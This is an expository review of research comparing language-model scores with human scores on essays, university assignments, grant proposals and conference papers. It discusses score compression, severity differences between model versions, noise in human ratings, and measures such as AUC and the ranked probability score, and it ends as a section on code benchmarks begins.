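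University marking shows the same pattern. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. When two assignments were ten points apart in the human marks, the models typically put them only 2.5 to 3 points apart. The three models' combined marks were about 12 points too high for work below 50 and about 12 points too low for First-class work (70 and above).

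Even a perfect model would show some of this pattern, because of regression to the mean. The essays a human rater scores highest are probably good, but they are also more likely than most to have been scored too high. The rater in the previous section gives scores with a reliability of 0.64. If those scores average 60, essays the rater scores 80 have true scores averaging 60 + 0.64 × 20, or about 73. A model that gives every essay its true score will therefore look about seven points too severe on these essays, and about seven points too lenient on essays the rater scores 40.

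The human agreement of 0.745 gives a rough idea of how much this matters for ASAP 2.0. If we treat it as the reliability of the human scores, essays that humans scored 6 should have true scores averaging about 5.2, and those scored 1 should average about 1.5. The models gave them 4.0 and 2.15. So noise in the human scores accounts for perhaps two-fifths of the apparent compression, and the models for the rest. The figures for university marking are harder to interpret because each assignment had only one official mark. Correlations between pairs of human markers in earlier British studies ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, so the official marks could contain a lot of noise or very little.

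*LLM Judges as Raters*, by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, tests for compression more directly, using four sets of essays from the original ASAP collection that were scored by two independent raters. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's score and then measured the models' errors against the second rater's score, whose errors had not affected the grouping. On two of the sets, all 11 models tested still compressed the scale. The third set showed no compression. On the fourth, a set of long narrative essays, the effect reversed, and the models became relatively more generous as the essays improved. Compression is therefore real and common, but a teacher can't assume it will occur on a new kind of assignment.

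### Length, style and small mistakes

Human scores on ASAP 2.0 rise with essay length, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The models' scores tracked length less closely, with a median correlation of 0.42. A typical model overscored the shortest fifth of essays (234 words or fewer) by 0.52 points and underscored the longest fifth by 0.78. Rangel and Davalos also scored essays by word count alone, using 100 human-scored essays to convert word counts into scores. This method reached a QWK of 0.688 on the remaining essays, higher than any of the open-weight models.

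Rangel and Davalos raise the possibility that the raters reward length for its own sake, in which case a model that ignores length is closer to the rubric. Alternatively, longer essays by schoolchildren may tend to have better-developed arguments, and the models may fail to give credit for the development. Mathew and colleagues read some of the essays on which models and humans differed most, and their findings fit the second explanation. The models overrated short essays that were readable and on topic but barely supported their claims, and they marked down long, well-argued essays for spelling and punctuation. A grammar checker flagged at least one error in every essay with the top human score, so the human raters must have tolerated some mistakes. But Mathew and colleagues read only selected cases, and they say that no available dataset can test the explanation.

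The comments did not reveal these errors. Essays with low model scores generally received more criticism and those with high scores more praise, so a student with an unfairly low score would also get a list of faults that seemed to justify it.

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each psychology assignment, such as vocabulary, sentence structure and length. The models' combined marks correlated reliably with 20 of them and the human marks with only five. Sentence complexity and readability predicted the models' marks but had no detectable relationship with the human marks. Summaries of these features, together with the university, explained 32% to 37% of the variance in each model's marks and 11% of the variance in human marks. Noise in the human marks explains only part of this gap. Even if half the variance in human marks were noise, the features and the university would explain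 only about 22% of the rest.

### How far apart models are in severity

Sunkavalli's study is the most thorough measurement of severity. It was pre-registered, meaning its hypotheses and methods were fixed before data collection, and it covers 1,400 American essays from ASAP as well as the 977 Brazilian practice essays. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient of the 12 models averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below. The total is the sum of five criteria scored in steps of 40, so the 219-point gap between these two models averages more than one step per criterion.

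This did not show in the correlations with the human scores, which were all between 0.47 and 0.56. The table compares six of the models, with negative numbers for scores below the human average.

| Model | Brazilian essays: average difference from human scores (of 1,000 points) | Brazilian essays: correlation with human scores | American essays: average difference from human scores (% of the scale) |
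|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them. The zero point is therefore uncertain, but this doesn't affect the 219-point difference between the models. On the American essays, which trained raters scored, the two humans' average scores differed by 1% of the scale or less, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven models will naturally be more spread out than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the humans'.

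Differences of this size matter most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays when the human score would have passed them. On one American set with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the share of all essays that a trained rater passed and a model failed ranged from 11% to 86% across models, with a median of 66%. With a second trained rater in place of the model, the share was 4%. Calibrating the AI scores on human-scored essays removes much, but not all, of this error.

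Severity was less of a problem for comparisons between models. Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for severity would change which models had the highest QWK and found no reversal larger than chance would produce, but the study could only have detected large reversals.

### Why some studies call models harsh and others lenient

Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, found that ChatGPT and Llama gave ASAP essays lower scores than human raters did, and ChatGPT's scores were especially low. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays at a British university, and the models mostly gave higher marks than the human markers did. Both findings can be correct, because how strictly a model marks depends on several things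 that differed between the studies.

How far AI scores differ from human scores depends partly on the model. Among the 18 open-weight models tested on ASAP 2.0, the average difference from the human scores ranged from −0.49 to +0.28 points, and 12 of the 18 scored lower than the human raters on average. Models from the same family also differed, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaging 0.04 points below the human scores and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.28 above them.

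The exam and its human raters also affect how severe a model appears. In Sunkavalli's results, Llama 3.3 was the only lenient model of the 12 on the Brazilian essays, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest. On the American essays, Llama 3.3 was slightly more severe than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The form of the rubric can also matter. When Sunkavalli asked for a single overall score on the Brazilian essays instead of five separate ones, the severity of some models changed by more than three-quarters of a human standard deviation.

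The way the user runs the session can also change the marks. Kay and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same essays and rubric in two ways. Its average was 3.6 points below the human average of 66.1 when it marked the essays separately, and 7.3 points above when it marked them one after another in the same chat. The difference of almost 11 points is more than the width of a British degree class, and most users would choose between the two methods without thinking about it. Kay and colleagues don't know the cause, and they did not test whether the marks rose as the chat went on.

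Compression makes a model look lenient on weak work and harsh on strong work. A teacher of struggling writers and a teacher of an advanced class could therefore disagree about the same model's severity, and both could be right about their own classes. A model's average severity is hard to interpret without the distribution of human scores.

### New versions

Sunkavalli's 12 models included five pairs in which one model was the successor of the other. Severity changed by more than chance in every pair:

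| Change of model | Change in average score (of 1,000 points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that used Sonnet 4.5 in spring and Sonnet 4.6 in autumn would see its students' average score fall by about three-quarters of a standard deviation even if their writing had not changed. The two Sonnet updates show that the direction of the change was unpredictable. All the models ran on one company's servers, so some of the change could come from the software that runs them, but the effect on the school would be the same.

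QWK clearly changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction. Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli had expected updates to change severity but leave QWK about the same, so that anyone watching only QWK would miss them. A change in QWK still doesn't show whether scores have gone up or down, and therefore what correction they need.

Conversely, a school that checks only the average score can miss a drop in agreement with human raters, as measured by QWK. On ASAP 2.0, GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3 were almost equally lenient, at 0.10 and 0.11 points above the human scores, but QWK fell from 0.60 to 0.50. A school therefore needs to check both the average score and QWK.

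### Scoring the same essay again

Most models give similar scores when asked to score the same essay again. In Sunkavalli's study, nine of the 12 models were consistent enough that a single score reached a reliability of 0.80 across repeats, and the other three needed two scores. The marks for the psychology assignments were even more consistent, with intraclass correlations of at least 0.97 across five repeats. Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the remaining variation, depending on the model.

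Averaging repeated scores makes the result more consistent but doesn't correct a model that scores too harshly. With a hundred scores averaged for each Brazilian essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would still be about 189 points too low on average. On three of the four American essay sets, a second trained rater came closer to the first rater's scores than the best model did, even with three of the model's scores averaged.

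Shared errors limit the gain from averaging different models. Corsi and colleagues found that all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if the errors were independent. Matching scores from three chatbots therefore tell a student less than three independent opinions would. Combining the models gave no reliable improvement over the best single model at any of the three universities. The models also agreed with each other most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. On ASAP 2.0, taking the median score of the three best models gave a QWK of 0.594, slightly below GLM-5.2 alone.

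### Halo

When a model scores several criteria at once, its overall impression of the essay can affect every score. This halo effect is hard to measure because good writers tend to be good at several things, so high scores on both argument and grammar are not evidence of it. Sunkavalli used the Rasch model to remove the effects of essay quality, rater severity and criterion difficulty, and then examined the remaining errors. These errors correlate if a rater who is unexpectedly generous about an essay's grammar also tends to be unexpectedly generous about its argument.

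The planned comparison suggested that models had more halo than people. The average correlation was 0.26 for the models and 0.15 for trained human raters, a difference just large enough to meet the threshold Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the models had scored Brazilian essays on five criteria, while the humans had scored American essays on different ones. A reviewer objected, so Sunkavalli had the models score the American essays on the humans' criteria, and this time the models had less halo than the humans. On one set of essays, the median model had a correlation of 0.19 and the two humans had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the median model had 0.37 and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59.

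The reversal does not establish that models have less halo than people. The same human scores gave figures between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when the analysis included the models. A measure that depends this much on which other raters are included can't support comparisons between studies. Sunkavalli treats the question as open, and acknowledges that a different first result might never have led to the second test.

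For a student deciding which part of an essay to work on, accurate scores on each criterion matter as much as avoiding halo, and the results for accuracy are poor. In the bioscience study, GPT-4o's average overall mark was within about one point of the human average when it marked essays separately, but its average mark for presentation was eight points too low. *Evaluating the consistency between human raters and three AI systems* (2026), a study of argumentative essays, found that no system was consistently closest to the human scores across all the traits examined.

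### From one university to another

A result from one institution is weak evidence about results at another. On the psychology assignments, the highest QWK from any of the three models or their combinations was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. GPT-5.4 was the best individual model at Cambridge and the worst at Manchester Metropolitan, where Claude Opus 4.6 did best.

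Compression could explain such differences if one university had more very good or very weak work. But Corsi and colleagues calculated that giving Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan the same mix of grades would remove only about an eighth of the gap in average error between them. Among assignments that human markers put in the 60s, the error at Manchester Metropolitan was still more than twice that at Cambridge. The cause could be the assignments, the students' writing or the marking, since less consistent human marks would also make the models look worse.

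Corsi and colleagues also tried 27 prompts, varying the amount of rubric, the information about typical grades and the marking procedure. Across these prompts, Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points and GPT-5.4's from 8.8 to 9.5. Each model had a different best prompt. The prompts that worked best at one university were not reliably the best at another, but this comparison used as few as 27 assignments from Cambridge, so chance could explain much of the disagreement.

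### When the human score is the weak point

All these comparisons count any difference from the human score as the model's error, which can be misleading, as a French study shows. Wilkens and colleagues first tested their specialised scoring systems on exam essays with two human ratings each. The best system had a QWK of 0.89 with the official level. The individual raters had 0.91, but they had an advantage because their own ratings had helped set that level. The researchers then used 961 other essays, each rated by 9 to 55 people. Against this more reliable standard, the system reached 0.92, and two raters picked at random for each essay reached 0.88 and 0.89.

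The result shows that a better reference can reverse the order of human and machine, but those systems had learned from thousands of French exam essays, so it does not show that a chatbot would also overtake human raters. The reference probably isn't the main problem for GLM-5.2 on ASAP 2.0. With human agreement of 0.745, a perfect model could reach a correlation of about 0.86 with a single rater, far above the 0.604 QWK that GLM-5.2 achieved. The gap is smaller on the original ASAP essays, where the best models' correlations with one trained rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69 across the four sets, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the other rater. On the long narrative essays, the best model beat the human, 0.69 to 0.62. The Brazilian essays each have only one set of scores, so this comparison isn't possible, and the correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 could reflect mediocre models, inconsistent human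 scoring or both.

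## Papers and grant proposals: AI scores compared with experts who disagree

Conferences and research funders mostly ask busy specialists whether work is new, sound and important, and leave them to interpret the scale, whereas testing programmes train their raters. The specialists often disagree, which limits how closely any model's scores can match theirs.

### Two committees for the same paper

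NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured the disagreement by sending the same papers to two committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Both committees accepted 22 of the 166 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

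*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers; they would have disagreed on 35.1% if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, compared with about 77% for random decisions. The committees agreed least on which papers were best. One set of committees chose 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

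The committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.575 in 2021. If each committee had three reviewers, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that the scores of two individual reviewers from different committees would correlate at only about 0.3.

Cortes and Lawrence get a higher figure from a statistical model that divides each score into the paper's quality, the reviewer's general severity and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Quality had a variance of 1.28, opinion 1.27 and severity 0.24, so two reviewers' scores should correlate at about 0.50 after correcting for severity. But the averages from two sets of three such reviewers would then correlate at 0.75, well above the 0.55 that the experiment found. One likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper and bring their scores closer together, so they agree more with their colleagues than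 with outsiders. In 2021, discussion barely changed the correlation between separate committees' average scores, which was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it.

This matters for judging models because most datasets contain only one committee's scores, and a ceiling calculated from those scores may be too high. *The Review Lottery* (2026) tries to estimate the disagreement between committees from the ordinary public reviews of ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. With three reviewers per paper, its simulation for 2021 gives an estimate of disagreement very close to the 23.0% that NeurIPS observed, so other conferences may be able to estimate their own noise without reviewing papers twice.

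### Grant proposals

Grant reviewers judge proposed work, and they agree no better than reviewers of finished papers. Pier and colleagues (2018) found low agreement among reviewers of the same applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, found similarly low agreement on 2,267 British proposals from four funding calls in the social sciences, engineering and physical sciences. The average rank correlation between two reviewers' scores was 0.24.

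Panellists, who choose among the shortlisted proposals, had a correlation of 0.38. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that they may use the scale more consistently. But panellists also saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so their errors were probably not independent, which would raise the correlation. The shortlist would lower it, because it leaves out the weak proposals that panellists would most easily have agreed on.

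Thelwall and colleagues then had six language models score the proposals. The funder required the models to run offline in a secure environment, so the researchers used open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. The best results came from Google's Gemma 3 27B, with ten scores per proposal averaged across differently worded prompts. These averages correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average score and 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores.

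These numbers need to be compared with the highest correlation possible, because on their own they look close to useless. If two reviewers correlate at 0.24, a model that gave every proposal its true score would correlate with one reviewer at √0.24, or 0.49. The table gives the same calculation for the average of three reviewers, a typical number here, and for panellists.

| Compared with | Gemma 3 27B | One more human | Perfect model |
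|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Average of three reviewers | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| One panellist | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Gemma's 0.26 should be compared with the 0.34 that another reviewer would reach against the same average, rather than with the lower 0.24 between two reviewers. Dividing 0.19 by 0.49 gives an estimated correlation of 0.38 between Gemma and the consensus of all qualified reviewers, compared with 0.49 for a single human. Gemma therefore provided somewhat less information than one reviewer.

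Thelwall and colleagues also express the result as choices between two proposals. Gemma picked the one with the higher average reviewer score 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the funding call. A perfect model would do so about 75% of the time, and random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

Noise in the human scores is a weaker explanation for Gemma's low correlations with panellists. In the two engineering and physical sciences calls, panellists correlated with each other at about 0.50, so a perfect model could have reached a correlation of about 0.71 with any one of them, but Gemma reached 0.19 or less.

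The study probably understates what AI can do, because Gemma 3 27B is small and far behind the current leading models, and the researchers had only the "vision" and "approach" sections of each proposal. The reviewers could also judge the team, the budget and the plans for data and ethics. These results don't show how much better a stronger model with the full proposal would do.

In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) ran a similar test on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. Across models, the average correlation with the expert scores was 0.22. The best result was 0.33, from Gemma 3 27B using only titles and summaries. With the full text, Gemma's correlation was 0.24, although with 142 proposals the difference could be due to chance. The reviewers agreed unusually well, at about 0.59, so there was more room for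 a model to do better.

This competition also illustrates why agreement with experts can be the wrong goal. In 1997, Wennerås and Wold showed that women who applied had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. If reviewers shared that bias, it became part of the consensus that the models had to match. The researchers testing the models removed personal information from the proposals, so in that case a model that judged the science perfectly would still have scored lower on agreement because it didn't reproduce the bias.

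### Scores for conference papers

Most studies of AI reviewing use ICLR papers because the conference publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Early comparisons using its 2026 papers found that AI scores were far too high. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores for 60 papers of 7.3 from GPT, 6.1 from Claude and 4.3 from human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) covers 50 papers, also with a human average of 4.3, and reports averages of 6.8 from GPT-5 and 7.9 from both Llama 4 and Qwen3.

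The AI scores in Fichtl and colleagues' study were also too close together, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.0, compared with 1.9 for human reviewers. GPT-5 still ranked the papers reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score, but Llama 4 and Qwen3 did not. They gave accepted and rejected papers nearly the same average score, so an author who received a 7.9 from either model learned almost nothing from it.

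More recent results no longer show that AI reviewers are generous in general. In *Style Over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had six models review 504 papers, half of them accepted, and the average ratings ranged from 3.55 for GPT-5.5 to 8.02 for Qwen3 VL. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), four AI reviewers rated 80% to 99% of 150 papers a weak accept or better, while two others rated only 7% to 17% that highly. ICLR accepted 27.4% of submissions that year. The six reviewers also ranked the papers differently, with rank correlations between pairs of models from 0.15 to 0.66.

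Changing the prompt can bring a model's average score closer to the human average without much improving its agreement with humans on which papers are better. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, tested ten prompts with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 7,083 papers from ICLR 2024. Instructions about how selective the conference is, including a rule to choose the lower rating when undecided, reduced the model's average excess over human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20, but its rank correlation with human averages rose only from 0.377 to 0.387. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), a stricter prompt moved Claude Sonnet 5's average score from 0.42 points above the human average to 0.34 below it and raised its rank correlation from 0.50 to 0.57.

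The newest models still score papers within a narrow range. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) tested 20 models on submissions to ICLR 2027, which has a four-point scale from clear rejection to clear acceptance. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, and human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. Even prize-winning papers rarely scored outside the middle of the scale, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 1 or 2 to 16 of the 20 award papers it did not recognise.

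When almost every score is a 2 or a 3, a small change in severity can reverse most of the verdicts. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, Claude Opus 4.6 put 62% on the accept side, while Claude Opus 5.5 put only 10% there, and no paper moved up. Telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions did not close the gap.

The models could distinguish between papers better than their ratings suggested. Guo also asked each model where a paper would fall among all submissions, as a percentile, and compared the answers with the average of two human reviewers. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated at 0.44 with that average, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer's ratings. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.42, so the advantage could be small or nonexistent. But these reviewers agreed so little that even a perfect model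 would have reached only about 0.55. If 0.44 is roughly right, Opus 5.5 ranks papers much better than Gemma ranked grant proposals, and probably at least as well as one extra reviewer.

### Predicting acceptance

An author usually wants to know whether the paper will be accepted. Researchers often measure how well scores predict acceptance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1.

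Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI scores on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with at least one review of each kind. They used a detector to identify the AI-generated reviews, which reviewers had submitted as their own. The average human score had an AUC of 0.822, and the average AI score had an AUC of 0.710.

Human scores predicted decisions better than AI scores did, but the comparison favours them. Only about a fifth of reviews were AI-generated, so a paper's average human score usually combined more reviews and was less noisy. The detector examined only the text of a review, so some scores counted as AI scores may have been chosen by reviewers who had a chatbot write the review. The people making the decisions received both kinds of score, so neither figure shows how well an outsider could predict those decisions.

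In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed 504 papers separately from the conference and reached an AUC of 0.71. The NeurIPS results imply that one committee's decision to accept or reject predicts the other's with an AUC of about 0.67. This suggests that 0.71 is respectable and that nobody should expect an outside reviewer to get close to 1. It doesn't show that Sonnet 4.6 beats a committee, because a committee's full scores contain more information than its decision, and the conferences differ.

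An author might prefer a probability of acceptance. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts as the average squared difference between the probability and the result, counted as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, so lower is better. With half the papers accepted, forecasting 50% every time scores 0.250. After Macharla Vasu and colleagues converted the AI ratings into probabilities, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.215 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.243, barely better than forecasting 50% every time.

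How the question is asked also affects AI scores of papers. On papers that ICLR 2026 had already accepted or rejected, Guo found that GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing, while its percentiles had an AUC of 0.66. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 0.51 and 0.72. The sample had at most 40 papers per model, but the gain was larger than chance would explain for both. An author whose paper only ever gets a 2 from a chatbot may therefore learn more by asking for a percentile.

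AI models have been worse at distinguishing among accepted papers than at separating accepted papers from rejected ones. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 equal numbers of ICLR papers that the conference had rejected, accepted as posters or accepted as talks. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none scored the talks higher than the posters. Human reviewers did, giving talks a median score of 6.5 and posters 5.33. This is weak evidence that the models fail to recognize the best papers, since the conference had the human scores when it chose the talks. When a second committee at NeurIPS made the same kind of choice, it mostly failed to reproduce the first committee's selections.

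In any test on past papers, the model may remember the papers. Given only the titles of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 and correctly named the first author in all 27 cases where it gave a name. In another of Guo's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in 11 reviews that it recognised the paper, and it accepted all 11. At its usual acceptance rates, it would have accepted about five. Four of the 11 had been rejected or withdrawn. To ensure that the model could not know the outcomes, Guo registered an analysis of ICLR 2027 submissions in advance. The conference will announce those decisions on 16 December 2026.

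### Closer to the experts than they are to each other

One model seems to have outperformed human reviewers in a study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues. For each paper, they excluded one human reviewer and averaged the other reviewers' scores. They then measured how far the excluded reviewer's score and the model's score were from that average, and subtracted each distance, as a fraction of the scale, from 1, so a higher result means closer agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882, the human reviewers 0.835, GPT-5.5 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791.

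A rater can do well on this measure by staying near the middle. Suppose four reviewers give a paper 3, 3, 7 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. A reviewer who gave a 3 is 2.67 points from the other three reviewers' average of 5.67 and scores 0.73. A reviewer who gave a 7 also scores 0.73. A rater who gives every paper a 5 without reading it is only 0.67 points from the average of any three reviewers and scores 0.93.

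The same problem arises in less extreme cases. Measured by squared distance, a rater who gives every paper the overall average will beat a human reviewer whenever two reviewers correlate below 0.50, assuming reviewers differ only in their opinions of particular papers. Below that point, the noise in the reviewer's score adds more to the distance than the reviewer's knowledge of the paper removes. Reviewers from different NeurIPS committees correlate at about 0.3 and the British grant reviewers at 0.24, so the constant rater would beat a human reviewer in both cases.

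Sonnet 4.6 did more than give a constant score, which can't produce an AUC of 0.71. But the measure rewards the right level as well as good judgement, and Sonnet's average rating of 4.68 was probably near the human average, while GPT-5.5 averaged 3.55. Qin and colleagues show that a model's ratings can move closer to the human ones while it gets worse at telling good papers from bad. One of their prompts told DeepSeek to form a preliminary rating and then usually lower it by about a point. Compared with the basic prompt, this cut the average distance from the human mean from 1.58 points to 0.96, but the rank correlation fell from 0.377 to 0.321.

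### The expert distribution as a target

All these comparisons reduce the human reviews to a single number. Suppose four reviewers give one paper 2, 5, 5 and 6 on a six-point scale, and four reviewers give another 4, 4, 5 and 5. Both papers average 4.5, but their authors need different advice. The first author should find out why one reviewer gave a 2. The reviewer may have found a serious flaw, misunderstood the method or objected to the whole approach, and each calls for a different response. The second author has no such objection and would probably gain more from general improvements to the paper.

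A model could help both authors by forecasting the expert distribution, for example by estimating that a quarter of qualified reviewers would give a paper a 2. The ranked probability score is a standard way to grade such a forecast:

RPS = Σ (F(k) − O(k))², summed over every score k except the highest

F(k) is the forecast probability that a reviewer gives a score of k or less, and O(k) is 1 if the reviewer does so and 0 otherwise. The RPS is a sum of Brier scores, one for each cut-off on the scale, and lower is better. With several reviewers, we can average the RPS across them. Unlike a measure based only on the probability of the exact score, the RPS gives partial credit for near misses, so a forecast of 5 does better than a forecast of 2 when the reviewer gives a 6.

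One forecast for the papers above might give equal chances to a 4 and a 5. Another might give a 25% chance to a 2, 50% to a 5 and 25% to a 6.

| Forecast | Paper with scores 2, 5, 5, 6 | Paper with scores 4, 4, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half 4s, half 5s | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| A quarter 2s, half 5s, a quarter 6s | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Both forecasts average 4.5, so both would look perfect for both papers if only averages were compared. In each case, the forecast with the right spread gets the better RPS. Even that forecast doesn't score zero, because no single forecast can assign 100% probability to every reviewer's score when reviewers disagree. Forecasters also get their best expected RPS by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

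Four reviews are too few to establish the distribution of scores for one paper. If one in ten qualified reviewers would give a paper a 2, only about a third of four-person panels will include such a reviewer. Evaluators therefore have to test forecasts over many papers. When a model forecasts a 25% chance of a score of 2 or below for each paper in a large group, about a quarter of the group's reviews should have such a score.

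### Error or a difference of view

Some disagreement among reviewers is error. A reviewer may overlook an experiment in the appendix or score more harshly than everyone else. In the 2014 NeurIPS scores, differences in reviewers' overall harshness accounted for only about 9% of the variance, so correcting for them would leave most of the disagreement.

Missed fatal flaws do not explain many of the disagreements either. In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review some papers and planned to accept any that either committee wanted, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. Of the 203 papers on which the committees disagreed, the conference rejected four for that reason. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether the flaw was fatal. Smaller mistakes could still account for many of the disagreements.

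Much of the rest probably reflects what reviewers value. One may care most about originality and another about thorough experiments. In fields with competing schools of thought, a proposal's score can depend on which school the reviewer belongs to. Even co-authors, who know the work well, disagreed about a third of the time when NeurIPS asked them to rank the papers they had written together.

Researchers could use generalizability theory to separate the causes of disagreement. If reviewers rescore a paper months later without seeing their first scores, any changes show inconsistency within a person. If reviewers with similar backgrounds give similar scores, and differ from those with other backgrounds, the disagreement probably reflects a real difference of view. If reviewers disagree about a fact, such as whether a proof has a gap, checking the proof can settle it.

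How a model should treat disagreement between reviewers depends on the author's question. If the author wants to know the chance of acceptance, the forecast should include reviewers' errors, such as misreading the paper, because they affect the decision. An assessment of how good the paper is should exclude those errors but keep the differences of view, because averaging the views hides that specialists are divided. Cortes and Lawrence make a related argument for some inconsistency between committees. If every committee were prejudiced against the same type of paper, it would never be accepted, whereas varied committees give it a chance.

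### Whether models can forecast the spread

So far, researchers have mostly compared the overall distribution of AI ratings with that of human ratings. *PRAIB* (2026) found that general-purpose models gave too many 7s and 8s and too few low scores. OpenReviewer, a model trained on real reviews, came closest to the human distribution. In *GUIDE* (2025), a study of AI advice on research ideas, the variance was 1.46 for human ratings and between 0.10 and 0.26 for AI ratings, including those from the model trained for the task.

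Matching the overall distribution of human ratings is much easier than forecasting the spread of ratings for a particular paper. A program could match the overall distribution almost perfectly by drawing every rating at random from past human ratings, without reading any of the papers.

Treating several models' scores as a panel would probably make experts look more united than they are. In Baumann and colleagues' test, AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found that the ratings in fully AI-generated reviews fell in so narrow a range that they failed to separate good papers from weak ones. A single model's next-token probabilities don't measure expert disagreement either, because they describe what the model is likely to write.

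A forecast of a paper's review scores should be more accurate than one based only on past scores. Guo reports that, of 125,031 initial reviews at ICLR 2027, 18.9% gave a 1, 57.5% a 2, 22.1% a 3 and 1.5% a 4. Forecasting those percentages for every paper gives an average RPS of about 0.35. Forecasting a certain 2 for every paper gives 0.44, and a certain 3 gives 0.97, so a chatbot that answers "3" with no probabilities would do far worse than a table of past scores. A model has to score below 0.35 to show that its forecasts reflect something about the individual paper. Researchers could run this test with ICLR's public reviews if they collected the forecasts before the reviews appeared.

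## Code: AI and automated verdicts compared with maintainers' decisions

Computer code looks easier to judge than an essay or a grant proposal, because a computer can run it. Programmers write tests, short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. If a function should sort a list and returns 3, 1, 2, it fails, however well its author explains it. Test results need no correction for a grader's severity, and flattery can't change them.

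AI companies have relied heavily on such verdicts. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch counts as working if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls this the most visible case of a wider problem, which includes errors in the supposedly correct answers and models that had already been trained on the test problems.

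### What tests leave out

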